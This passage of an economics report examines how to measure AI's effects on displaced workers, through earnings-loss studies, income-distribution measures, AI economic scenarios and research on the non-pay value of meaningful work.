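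The 45% is therefore a share of the loss that follows a layoff, and does not mean that technology caused 45% of layoffs. It also can't simply be applied to AI. AI may require less software training than the tools of 2007 to 2017 did, because people can give it instructions in ordinary language. It may also remove the older tasks that let displaced workers earn something from their existing skills, which would leave fewer vacancies in the lower-paid occupations that took them in.

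### The China shock

Chinese exports grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American factories making furniture, clothing and electronics lost sales. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) modelled the effects across more than a thousand combinations of US states and industries. They attribute about 550,000 lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition, 16% of the decline between 2000 and 2007, but find that the United States as a whole gained.

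An earlier version, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro's *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (2015), estimated that Americans' welfare rose by 0.2% in the short run and 6.7% in the long run, while about a million jobs were lost. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, a gain of 0.2% is worth about $100. The published model nearly halved the estimate of job losses, so these estimates depend heavily on how economists build the model, including how easily they assume people can move to other work.

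In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked employers' payroll records to census data to follow workers from 2000 to 2019. They estimated each local labour market's exposure to Chinese competition from its mix of industries in 2000. Because American demand could also have affected imports, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of import growth that came from China. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (a step from average to well above average).

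| Effect on the local area | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points. By 2019 the more exposed places had more than made up for their lost factory jobs, but a smaller share of their residents had work because the population had grown. For example, if 70 of every 100 adults had jobs at the start, and the area then gained 2.1 jobs while its adult population grew to about 104.5, 72.1 adults would have jobs and the share in work would fall from 70% to 69%.

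The new jobs went mostly to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Many of the jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and health care, which tend to pay similar workers less than other industries do. Autor and colleagues suggest that older residents' pensions and publicly funded health care may have helped pay for some of these jobs. Total employment could therefore have recovered without any of the original factory workers returning to a job as good as the old one.

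The same increase in exposure cut the employment rate of people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 by almost one percentage point by 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, so the lasting damage was mainly in the kind of work they did. For every 100 of these workers, about 1.2 fewer still had a local factory job, 1.6 fewer worked in another area, and 2.5 more worked locally outside manufacturing.

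Workers who began in the bottom or middle third of the national pay range became less likely to reach the top third. The middle group also became more likely to fall to the bottom third. Some of the middle group lost their chance of promotion to well-paid work while staying in local factories, a loss that a study of layoffs would have missed. Workers who began in the top third had almost caught up by 2019.

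The finding that fewer people moved away also casts doubt on the national estimate. Models such as Caliendo and colleagues' rely on workers moving between areas, but Autor and colleagues find little evidence of such movement. If a model makes it too easy to leave a declining town, it will understate what people lose by staying. Autor and colleagues' own estimates leave out benefits that reached every place alike, such as cheaper goods, because they compare more exposed places with less exposed ones.

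### How long the losses took to show

Each of these losses took years to reach the public debate, though often the records already existed.

| Shock | When the original workers' loss could be measured | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones, 1920–1940 | At the next census, up to 10 years after a city switched | 2020 |
| Pennsylvania layoffs, 1980–1986 | From up to four years before the layoff, though it took several years afterwards to show that the loss lasted | 1992 |
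| Chinese imports, from 2001 | During the 2000s, with well-paid work still scarcer for them in 2019 | 2014 for workers' earnings, 2025 for places and people together |

Pennsylvania already held the quarterly earnings records, and the main delay was that nobody had linked them to information about employers. A government that kept such records linked could see a drop in displaced workers' pay within a year, but linking would not shorten the wait to learn whether the drop was permanent. Denmark has records of this kind, but Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbots there covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release. In the China case, local employment had not recovered after ten years. An analyst who stopped then would have missed the later rebound in those places, and would not have seen that it failed to reach most of the original workers.

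### Why AI may follow a different course

Dial telephones replaced a switchboard's operators overnight but took decades to spread across the country. The telephone companies had to plan each change in advance, and Feigenbaum and Gross think this warning may have let girls choose different schooling or first jobs. In 2022, before ChatGPT, they thought it unlikely that 2% of local jobs would now disappear with less warning. An AI system can reach every city on the day of its release, so displaced workers may not have an unaffected town to move to. But firms still use AI for a small share of working hours, which gives some workers time to retire or retrain. If adoption speeds up, later cohorts will fare worse than the operators' history suggests.

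Office work was also growing, and many young women who might have been operators became typists and secretaries instead. Those occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. Data centres and skilled trades offer alternatives, but they employ few women and need different training. The operators' case shows that new work can appear quickly, but the weaker recovery in manufacturing cities and during the Depression shows that this depends on demand for workers from other employers.

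The workers also differ. The Pennsylvania and China studies mostly describe people with long experience in one firm or in factory towns. AI affects many office workers who have savings and skills that other employers want, and for them a loss of 25% is probably too pessimistic. That figure may be more accurate for a clerk with 20 years at one insurer. Kogan and colleagues found evidence that experienced white-collar staff lost pay even when technology helped their occupation, so a degree may not fully protect workers.

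The largest difficulty is that AI seems so far to have reduced hiring more than it has increased layoffs, while Jacobson and colleagues' method starts from the date someone leaves a job. In the version of the example economy where 80 well-paid workers retire and software replaces them, nobody is displaced, so the method would show no loss.

The China shock is a useful guide here. Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing shrank in places exposed to Chinese import competition mainly because fewer young men without degrees entered it, and to a lesser extent because existing workers left. Kogan and colleagues cite research on robots in Germany which found that existing workers' earnings rose while new entrants lost out. When firms shrink by not recruiting, studies should follow the people who would have been hired.

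A researcher can detect lost earnings, even if nobody was laid off, by comparing people who left education in different years. Suppose that people who left high school in 2016 in areas with many junior office jobs earned $3,000 a year more at 26 than similar people elsewhere. If the advantage at the same age is only $1,000 for those who left in 2023, the later group has lost $2,000 a year relative to the earlier one.

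The Census Bureau working paper on new graduates' earnings is a start, but nobody can yet know whether the loss it found will fade, because the class of 2023 will not have ten years of earnings until 2033. For people who left high school in 2023, the comparison at age 26 will be possible in about 2031.

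## Measuring who receives the gains

Studies that follow individual workers take years to produce results. To judge a claim about AI sooner, people need figures on how a country divides its income, but some of these show the loss of good jobs no better than GDP does.

### Average and median pay

When AI takes over 80 good jobs in the example economy, average pay falls 5.8%, from $43,125 to $40,633. Median pay, which is what the middle worker earns when workers are ranked by pay, stays at $40,000 because most people earned $40,000 before and after. Economists often prefer the median because a few very high salaries can't distort it, but for the same reason it doesn't respond to losses well above the middle.

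Average pay shows the loss in this example, but a few large raises could hide it. If firms had raised the 20 people who kept their good jobs from $70,000 to $188,125, average pay would still be $43,125.

Growth in the median earnings of full-time US workers went from above inflation to below it within months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that median earnings rose 4.6% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while prices rose 3.9%. In the year to the third quarter, median earnings rose only 1.5%, while prices rose 3.5%.

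Median pay can also rise because low-paid people lose their jobs, as happened in the pandemic. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, it rose 7% after inflation, while the number of full-time workers fell by 12.6 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

*True Weekly Earnings*, from the Ludwig Institute (LISEP), deals with part of this problem by including part-time workers and jobless people who are looking for work. Its median is $1,009 a week, compared with $1,214 on the official measure. The measure would not help in the example economy, where the median stays at $40,000 even if the 12 people who left the labour force count as earning nothing.

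### Pay growth by percentile

The 90th percentile is the pay that separates the top tenth of workers from everyone else. In the example economy, just over a tenth of workers had good jobs at the start, so the 90th percentile was $70,000. Afterwards only 2% had them, and the 90th percentile fell to $40,000. The 85th percentile didn't change, so an analyst has to look at several percentiles.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) calculates how much hourly pay has grown after inflation across the pay range. The table shows selected figures from EPI's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*.

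| Percentile | Average yearly growth, 2019–24 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | +2.4% | −0.3% |
| 30th | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| 50th | +0.9% | +0.8% |
| 70th | +0.8% | +1.4% |
| 90th | +1.1% | +0.4% |

The lowest-paid workers did best until 2024 and worst in 2025, which EPI attributes to a weakening labour market. AI is an unlikely cause, because low-paid jobs are mostly the least exposed to it.

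More recent data look more like the example economy. The 90th percentile of full-time weekly pay was $2,924 in the second quarter of 2026, up 0.8% on a year earlier, according to FRED. After inflation, it fell about 3%, while the median rose slightly. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts survey answers into $50-wide intervals, and warns that estimates move more slowly in an interval that contains a popular round number. A salary of $150,000 is $2,885 a week, which is in the same interval as every 90th-percentile reading since mid-2025, so some of the apparent stagnation may come from the method.

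The insurance clerk's $62,000 was close to the national median, so the national 90th percentile is also the wrong measure for this case. Among full-time workers with only a high-school diploma, the median was $994 a week in the second quarter and the 90th percentile was $1,959, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The clerk's $1,192 a week is well above that group's median. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the largest automation losses among the better-paid members of each group, so the 75th and 90th percentiles of non-graduates' pay are more useful measures.

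The findings also depend on the starting date. EPI's *High-end wages grew twice as fast as low- and middle-wages since 1979* measures the long rise in inequality, while Garcia and Glasner (2026), in *The Chart that Explains Work in America*, point out that pay has risen at every percentile since at least the mid-1990s. Both are true. Percentiles also describe positions on the pay scale rather than particular people, so if AI removed 80 good jobs from clerks and created 80 equally good ones for technicians, no percentile would change.

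### The labour share

Wage figures leave out profits, which is where most of the gains went in the example economy. The labour share brings them in.

The US labour share for businesses other than farms was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest figure available. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and much of the fall came before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reports that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the past year, while their labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%.

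Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower figure from the Commerce Department, which puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate for the work of the self-employed, so a comparison over time should not start with one measure and end with the other.

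Equipment that wears out quickly can lower the labour share without making owners richer. Suppose output is $100, pay is $55 and firms spend $15 replacing worn-out equipment. Firms then buy AI chips that add $3 to output but cost $3 a year to replace. If pay stays at $55, the labour share falls from 55% to 53.4%, but pay as a share of output after replacement costs is unchanged at 64.7%. Because spending on data centres is so high, a test of who receives the gains should include this net share too.

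The labour share also counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, and it doesn't show which workers lost. If the owners in the example economy had paid their extra $4.68 million to the 20 people who still had good jobs, the labour share would have risen.

### Dividing up the whole of national income

Distributional national accounts go further and assign every dollar of national income to somebody. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman set out a method for the United States in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018):

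1. They start with tax returns, which record roughly 60% of national income.
2. They estimate who receives the rest, including employer-paid health insurance, profits that companies keep, and income that people hide from the tax authorities.
3. They scale each kind of income to match the official national total.
4. They rank adults by income and calculate each group's share, both before and after taxes and government benefits.

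"Distributional National Accounts: Methods and Estimates for the United States" found that average income before tax and benefits rose by 60% between 1980 and 2014, while the average for the bottom half stayed at about $16,000. The top 1%'s share of total income rose from about 11% to 20%. Accounts of this kind would split the 3% growth in the example economy into a gain of 7.8 points for the owners and a loss of 4.8 points for workers.

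Gerald Auten and David Splinter used similar tax data in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) and found that the top 1% received about 14% of pre-tax income in 2019. They estimated that this share had risen roughly half as much since 1980, and that after taxes and benefits it had changed little. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about income that tax returns don't record.

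| Question to ask | Piketty, Saez and Zucman | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the hidden income? | Broadly, people who report similar income, in proportion to what they report | More people lower down, based on random tax audits |
| How are families compared? | Couples' income is split equally between the adults | Income is adjusted for household size, including children |
| Who benefits from public spending such as defence? | Mostly people with higher incomes, in proportion to income | Half is shared equally, half in proportion to income |

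Suppose people report $100 billion of income, of which the top 1% report $15 billion, and hide another $10 billion. If the hidden income follows the same pattern, the top 1% receive 15% of the total. If audits suggest that the top 1% hid only $0.5 billion, their share is 15.5 ÷ 110, or 14.1%. The assumption about who hid this small part of national income changes the estimate by almost a percentage point.

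Piketty, Saez and Zucman replied that Auten and Splinter spread untaxed business income too evenly, given how concentrated taxed business income is. That objection seems reasonable, but audits are also evidence, and nobody observes all the hidden income. Testing a claim about AI doesn't require settling the dispute, because a shift since 2022 that appears under both methods would be hard to dismiss as a product of either.

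The choice between income before and after benefits matters more for measuring the loss of good jobs. If the clerk lost $22,000 in pay and then qualified for public health insurance worth $8,000, the after-tax accounts would show a loss of roughly $14,000, ignoring any change in tax. That figure fairly describes the clerk's resources but understates the lost pay. Full tax records also take a couple of years to arrive, so the detailed accounts for 2026 are unlikely before 2028.

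### Adjusting average income for inequality

Some economists combine the size of an economy's income and its distribution in one number. In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the "equally distributed equivalent" income: the amount that, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual unequal incomes. For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ:

equivalent income = [(y₁^(1−ε) + y₂^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1 ÷ (1−ε))

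ε (epsilon) sets how much weight the formula gives to inequality. At 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and higher values give more weight to people on low incomes. When ε is 1, the result is instead the nth root of all n incomes multiplied together.

In a three-person example, a shop assistant earns $40,000, a claims adjuster $70,000 and a business owner $100,000. AI takes over the adjuster's work, the adjuster finds a job at $40,000, and the owner's income rises to $139,000. With ε at 1, equivalent income falls from $65,421 (the cube root of 40,000 × 70,000 × 100,000) to $60,587 (the cube root of 40,000 × 40,000 × 139,000).

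| ε | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | $70,000 | $73,000 | +4.3% |
| 0.5 | $67,739 | $66,362 | −2.0% |
| 1 | $65,421 | $60,587 | −7.4% |
| 2 | $60,870 | $52,453 | −13.8% |

The change counts as an improvement only if ε is below about a third. Choosing ε is a value judgement, so anyone who publishes the measure should show results for several values of ε. The measure also needs household incomes, because when ε is 1 or more, one person with no income makes the result for the whole country zero.

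Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a simpler index for monitoring the effects of AI. It uses the Gini coefficient, G, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has everything:

GAGI = [(1 − G) × real GDP per head ÷ consumer price index] ÷ [the same calculation for 2010]

In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by 1 − G. For the three people above, this gives $56,667 before and $51,000 after, a fall of 10%. All the inputs are public, so anyone could check the index.

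Dividing by consumer prices is a problem because real GDP already excludes inflation. If real GDP per head rose by 25% and prices by 40%, with no change in inequality, the index would fall by 11% even though people were better off. Kandasamy argues that the second adjustment is legitimate because households buy different things from those the country produces. That would justify correcting for the difference between consumer prices and the prices of what the country produces, not removing inflation twice. Kandasamy has not yet tested the index without the second adjustment.

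The error is large enough to drive the results. On Kandasamy's figures, the US Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by only 3%. The gap between GDP and the index widened after 2022, when AI spread, but high inflation would have widened it even without AI. In Kandasamy's pessimistic projection, ten years of 3% inflation lower the index by about 26%, compared with 2% to 3% from rising inequality.

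Even without the extra price adjustment, the index could overstate how widely gains are shared, because GDP includes the profits that companies keep, while Gini coefficients usually come from household surveys, which miss them. If AI's gains stayed inside companies, GDP would rise and the Gini coefficient might not change. Applying Sen's or Atkinson's formula to distributional accounts would avoid this problem.

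### What the scenarios assume

Economists have also used models to project how AI might divide future income. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, released in September 2026, lets users choose how much work AI can do, how widely firms adopt it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, and how long displaced workers take to find jobs. It then projects the state of the US economy in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and three illustrative cases.

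| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
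| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, workers as a whole receive almost none of the growth, because 45.2% of an economy that is 32.4% larger is about the same as 60% of the original one. The average wage still rises by 9.7%, partly because fewer people share the wage bill. The official US figure of 52.7% uses a narrower definition of labour income than the 60% starting point, so it doesn't mean that the country has already passed the substantial scenario.

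The split between workers and owners depends heavily on how easily firms can add equipment. In the extreme case, the average wage ends 9.2% below its no-AI path if adding equipment is difficult, and 30.1% above it if adding equipment is very easy. How quickly employers cut pay matters just as much. Korinek and colleagues' main version assumes that wages adjust slowly. When they let wages adjust at once, overall unemployment in the extreme case is 3.1%, lower than without AI, while pay in cognitive jobs is 42% lower. In that version, the unemployment rate would hide the loss of pay.

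Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, instead assume who receives the gains and estimate the effect on the federal budget. GDP would look the same in three of their four scenarios, about 16% higher after 30 years than it would otherwise be. One of these shares the extra income in proportion to what people already earn, another gives all of it to the top fifth, and the third also adds lasting job losses.

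In the fourth, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year, and GDP is 35% higher after 30 years. Labour force participation is 4 points lower and unemployment 2 points higher, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. People who keep their jobs gain only from better public services. Because capital income is taxed less than wages, federal debt falls by 49% of GDP compared with current projections, rather than the 94% it would fall if high earners' wages shared in the growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that tax revenue from rapid growth could help displaced workers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*). Under current tax rules, that revenue would be much smaller if the gains went to capital.

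Neither model includes the fall in spending that could follow if many people lost income. Nolan criticizes Anthropic's tool for this, and Dynan and colleagues mention the risk but don't pursue it. Both models also leave out hopeful possibilities. Dynan and colleagues don't examine a future in which AI helps lower-paid workers most, and some economists who reviewed Anthropic's model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Anthropic's model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could erase the 33.6% pay gain outside cognitive work, where many people without a degree have jobs.

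Neither model follows individual workers or separates them by education. In Korinek and colleagues' model, everyone in a group of occupations earns the same wage, and a displaced worker who changes group immediately earns the new group's wage. So even in the main version of the extreme scenario, anyone with a job earns at most 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while the clerk who moved to the warehouse lost 35%.

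## Valuing what work gives besides pay

The clerk who moved to the warehouse took a 35% pay cut and may have lost much else. Handling claims may have given the clerk a sense of helping people after a fire or a burglary, some freedom in how to settle a case, and a chance to use judgement that took years to develop. The job may also have brought respect from neighbours, the company of colleagues and a feeling that it would last. Such a move doesn't always bring these losses, because some warehouse jobs offer more company than an office does and some office jobs offer very little purpose. But wage data don't measure these differences, and an analyst who counts only the $22,000 in lost pay is assuming that they cancel out.

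Job quality indices, such as Gallup's, record whether a job has some of these qualities, but not how much losing them hurts people. Most of the evidence on that comes from people who lost work altogether.

### Why losing work hurts

In the winter of 1931–32, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and several colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. In about three-quarters of the families, nobody had a regular job. The villagers had more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. This was despite the library no longer charging for them. Many of the men could barely say how they had spent the day.

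The villagers were also very poor, so the study can't fully separate the effects of idleness from those of hunger. Jahoda later argued that a job has hidden functions besides providing an income. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and identity, and keeps them active. People may dislike a job and still depend on it for these things.

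The economists Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald tested the idea on a larger scale in 1994 with a British survey of about 6,000 people. Unemployed people scored about twice as high for mental distress as employees, and unemployment was linked to more distress than divorce was. A single survey can't show whether unemployment causes distress or distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs. But Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), in *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, cite six later studies as evidence that unemployment does far more psychological harm than the lost income can explain.

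In *Changing Identity* (2011), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb looked for the reason by following Germans into retirement. People who retire after long-term unemployment keep much the same daily life and nearly the same income, but nobody expects them to work any more. The researchers used a survey that asked people each year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

| Situation before retirement | Year before | First year retired |
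|---|---|---|
| Employed (about 2,100 people) | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Unemployed for at least two years (696 people) | 6.12 | 6.47 |

Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a press summary saying that unemployed people who retire gain about twice as much happiness as newlyweds do. Unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than similar men who had worked until they retired. Among women, the gain was clear only for those who had also been unemployed earlier in life. Many of the unemployed had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, so the result is unlikely to reflect happier people choosing to retire. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb also report that the gain was even larger for people who had not chosen when to retire.

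Hetschko and colleagues conclude that unemployment hurts because people of working age are expected to work, and that the daily structure and social contact that Jahoda emphasised matter little in the long run. The first conclusion is convincing, although a pension is also more secure than unemployment benefits, so relief from worry may explain part of the gain in well-being when unemployed people retire. The second goes too far, because the people in the study were about 60 and had already had at least two years to build a life without work, so their experience may not apply to someone of 30.

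If most of the harm comes from failing to meet social expectations, it falls mainly on the 12 people in the example economy who left the labour force, because the 68 who took worse jobs still do what others expect. An analyst can therefore learn little from evidence on unemployment about what the 68 lost apart from pay, and has to compare their old jobs with their new ones.

### Measuring whether work is meaningful

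Nikolova and Cnossen measured how meaningful people find their work with two questions from a European survey, which asked whether people feel they do useful work and whether their job gives them the feeling of work well done. They combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 100, using interviews with 48,420 employees in 30 countries in 2005, 2010 and 2015. They estimated how the score varied with three conditions that psychologists consider necessary for motivation: autonomy, competence (using one's skills and learning new ones) and relatedness (support from colleagues and managers).

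meaning = 0.126 × autonomy + 0.039 × competence + 0.166 × relatedness + other factors

If the warehouse job scores 40 points lower than the claims job for autonomy and 30 points lower for relatedness, the clerk's score for meaning would be about 10 points lower (0.126 × 40 + 0.166 × 30). In the survey, workers who scored 10 points lower for meaning were absent about one more day a year and wanted to retire 2.5 years earlier. Pay was not significantly linked to meaning, so a raise probably would not restore the lost points.

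Workers in skilled crafts and trades had the highest scores for meaningful work of any occupational group, and managers scored lower than machine operators and service workers. Graduates scored nearly 3 points lower than otherwise similar people with only a primary education.

These are correlations, which may arise partly because people who care about meaning seek out jobs with more autonomy. The typical worker already scores about 90, which leaves little room to detect improvement. The survey covers only people in work, so the average score would rise if AI removed the least meaningful jobs, just as average pay would rise if it removed the lowest-paid ones.

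### Putting a price on meaning

Economists can express the value of meaning in dollars by finding out how much pay people would give up for it. Suppose a survey offers 1,000 workers a job identical to their own except that it is clearly more useful to others. Of these, 600 would accept no pay cut, 250 would accept up to 5% and 150 would accept up to 10%. The average is:

(250 × 5% + 150 × 10%) ÷ 1,000 = 2.75% of pay

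On a salary of $62,000, that is $1,705 a year. If the clerk was one of the 150 and the warehouse job lacks this kind of usefulness, the clerk loses $22,000 + $6,200 = $28,200. If the clerk was one of the 600, the loss is $22,000. An average price can therefore be a poor guide to what one person has lost.

*Work meaning and fair wages* (2025) found a similar pattern in representative samples from the Netherlands and Germany. Only a minority would take lower pay for a job that did more for others, and the average pay cut accepted was well below what people would give up for flexible work. People who cared more about fairness were less willing to accept a cut. Some of them may have valued the work highly but objected to an employer paying less for it, in which case the average cut would understate how much people value such work.

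Researchers can also estimate the dollar value of a job's other benefits from the jobs people already have, but this works only if workers can choose between good alternatives. Suppose the claims job scores 80 for meaning and pays $62,000, while the warehouse job scores 60 and pays $40,000. Each extra point of meaning then comes with $1,100 more pay, which would wrongly suggest that employers have to pay people extra to accept meaningful work. The clerk would have kept both the pay and the meaning if the claims job had still existed.

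American evidence suggests that leaving out working conditions matters in practice. In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between hypothetical jobs with different pay and conditions, and checked the results against actual job choices. They found that including working conditions increases measured wage inequality. It would reduce inequality if low-paid workers were getting better conditions in return for lower pay.

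Dollar prices also depend on what people can afford. If the clerk would give up 10% of pay for useful work both before and after the move, the price falls from $6,200 to $4,000, although the clerk cares about useful work as much as ever. A government that added up such prices would count the same loss of meaning as smaller for poorer people. Reporting the price as a share of pay avoids part of this problem.

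### How much would people need to stop working?

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked people to put a price on their whole job instead of one quality of it. The survey covered 8,234 adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, of whom 7,106 were in work. It asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%, with their benefits unchanged. Slightly more than half said they would quit for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100% or less. One in five would not quit even for 120%.

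Jacobs's formula for the income a person would need is:

income needed = salary + (non-money value of working − non-money value of not working) ÷ value of an extra dollar

A clerk who earns $62,000 and would quit in return for 80% of that, or $49,600 a year, puts the difference in non-money value at −$12,400. The formula has no separate term for free time, so this figure combines the loss of purpose and company with the benefit of getting 40 hours a week back. A negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the clerk finds the job worthless. A colleague on the same salary who would refuse 120% of it to quit values the job at more than $12,400 a year above its salary.

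The share who refused 120% was similar among people with low (21%), middle (18%) and high incomes (22%), and only slightly higher among white-collar workers (21%) than blue-collar workers (17%). If these answers to hypothetical questions reflect what people would actually choose, an income that fully replaced the pay of people displaced by AI would still leave a substantial minority of every group worse off. The Indian sample consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs. Jacobs also works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

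Jacobs's finding that only 26% of workers are motivated mainly by pay is less reliable. Respondents rated the importance of pay, purpose, community and status, and about a third of those classified gave their top rating to more than one. Jacobs's rule for breaking ties generally favoured the motives other than pay, so the share who rated pay highest, alone or jointly, must be above 26%.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less money to quit, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs can't determine the direction of causation. But if fear of losing a job lowers the amount people ask for to quit, a survey taken after AI had made workers insecure would understate how much they used to value the work.

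### What automation does to those who stay

Automation can change a job without removing it. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combines worker surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with the number of robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries in 20 European countries. It estimates that doubling the number of robots lowers workers' sense of meaning by 0.9% and their autonomy by 1%. If food manufacturers adopted as many robots as carmakers, a 7.5-fold increase, the falls would be 6.8% and 7.5%, assuming each further increase does as much damage as the first.

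The loss of autonomy was mainly among workers with repetitive tasks and was larger for people without a degree. Workers who controlled machines through a computer lost no autonomy. The loss of meaning was similar across all groups. Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023), in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, suggest that these losses occurred because robots reduced physical work but made the remaining tasks more routine, with less mental challenge and human contact.

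The measured effects of AI are small so far. In *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people rated three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half read that an AI had written them and the rest that a human professional had. The AI label lowered people's sense that the task was meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. It also made them 3.4 percentage points less likely to write a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13%, mostly among the Dutch participants.

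The task took minutes and nobody's job depended on it, so the result shows only that the idea of AI doing creative work can discourage people. A 2025 experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues also cite, found that an AI label increased effort on a follow-up reading task. Effects can also wear off. When Noy and Zhang gave people access to ChatGPT, job satisfaction rose, but the gain had disappeared two weeks later.

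Surveys of workers mostly show little change in job satisfaction. Giuntella and colleagues (2025) found that working in an occupation exposed to AI was generally unrelated to job satisfaction, though people who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower wellbeing. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues (2026) found no link between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction, though heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (July 2026) found that nearly half of the software developers it studied disagreed that AI made their work more fulfilling. The developers' satisfaction with AI came largely from getting repetitive tasks done faster.

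These results may reflect how little people use AI more than how it affects the work it changes. Americans use AI in roughly 5% of their working hours. If it made those hours 30 points less meaningful on a 100-point scale, the average across all hours would fall by only 1.5 points. If AI use rose to half of all hours and had the same effect, the average would fall by 15 points.

Workers can also gain in ways that don't show up in pay or output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found no link between how much time workers saved with AI and how much more they produced, and identified extra leisure as one of their main benefits. An employee who finishes the day's work by four and relaxes until five is better off, though the gain may end if the employer notices.

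### The case against treating lost work as lost meaning

Many jobs are dull, dangerous or pointless. Nikolova and Cnossen cite research in which about one employee in ten considered their own job useless to society. Losing such a job could be a relief if the pay were replaced. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev point out that robots already clean sewers and detect bombs, and could free people for more creative tasks by taking over dull ones. They also cite American research in which robots reduced workplace injuries but worsened mental health.

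Whether AI removes drudgery depends on which tasks it takes and who decides. A claims clerk probably has a better job if AI fills in the forms and leaves more time for distressed customers, but probably a worse one if the clerk spends all day approving AI's decisions. *When AI Does the Work* cites an experiment with imagined jobs in which people expected work to be more meaningful if they took an active part in decisions than if they only monitored the system. Employers usually decide which tasks AI takes, and a company that claims to have removed drudgery should be able to say which tasks its staff no longer do and whether the staff disliked them.

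People can also find meaning outside employment. German employees were as satisfied after retiring as before. In Jacobs's survey, 57% of workers who valued their job mainly for its own sake said they would volunteer or care for others if they had an income but could no longer do the job. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79% said they would choose leisure or travel. Unemployment might hurt less if the expectation that adults should work faded. Research that Hetschko and colleagues cite found a smaller gap in happiness between unemployed and employed people in regions of Britain with higher unemployment.

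But retired people have a pension, a socially accepted reason not to work and usually a career behind them, while a displaced clerk of 35 has none of these. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that governments should not only count jobs but also judge the institutions that would replace each thing work provides, including social contact, status, skills and bargaining power. This is a sensible way to test a promise that people will flourish without jobs, though the paper is theoretical and doesn't show that any institution could replace what work provides.

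A government that ranked jobs by meaning would be telling people what to value. Someone may reasonably prefer a boring job that pays for a hobby or leaves time for children. Officials would probably favour professions like their own over the crafts and trades that scored highest in Europe. Nikolova and Cnossen argue that the need for autonomy and company differs from person to person, so no single workplace policy suits everyone. A government can avoid most of the problem by asking workers how their own jobs have changed instead of ranking occupations. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because people adapt to poor conditions, and a worker who has never had any say over the job may not report missing it.

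## Weighing gains against losses

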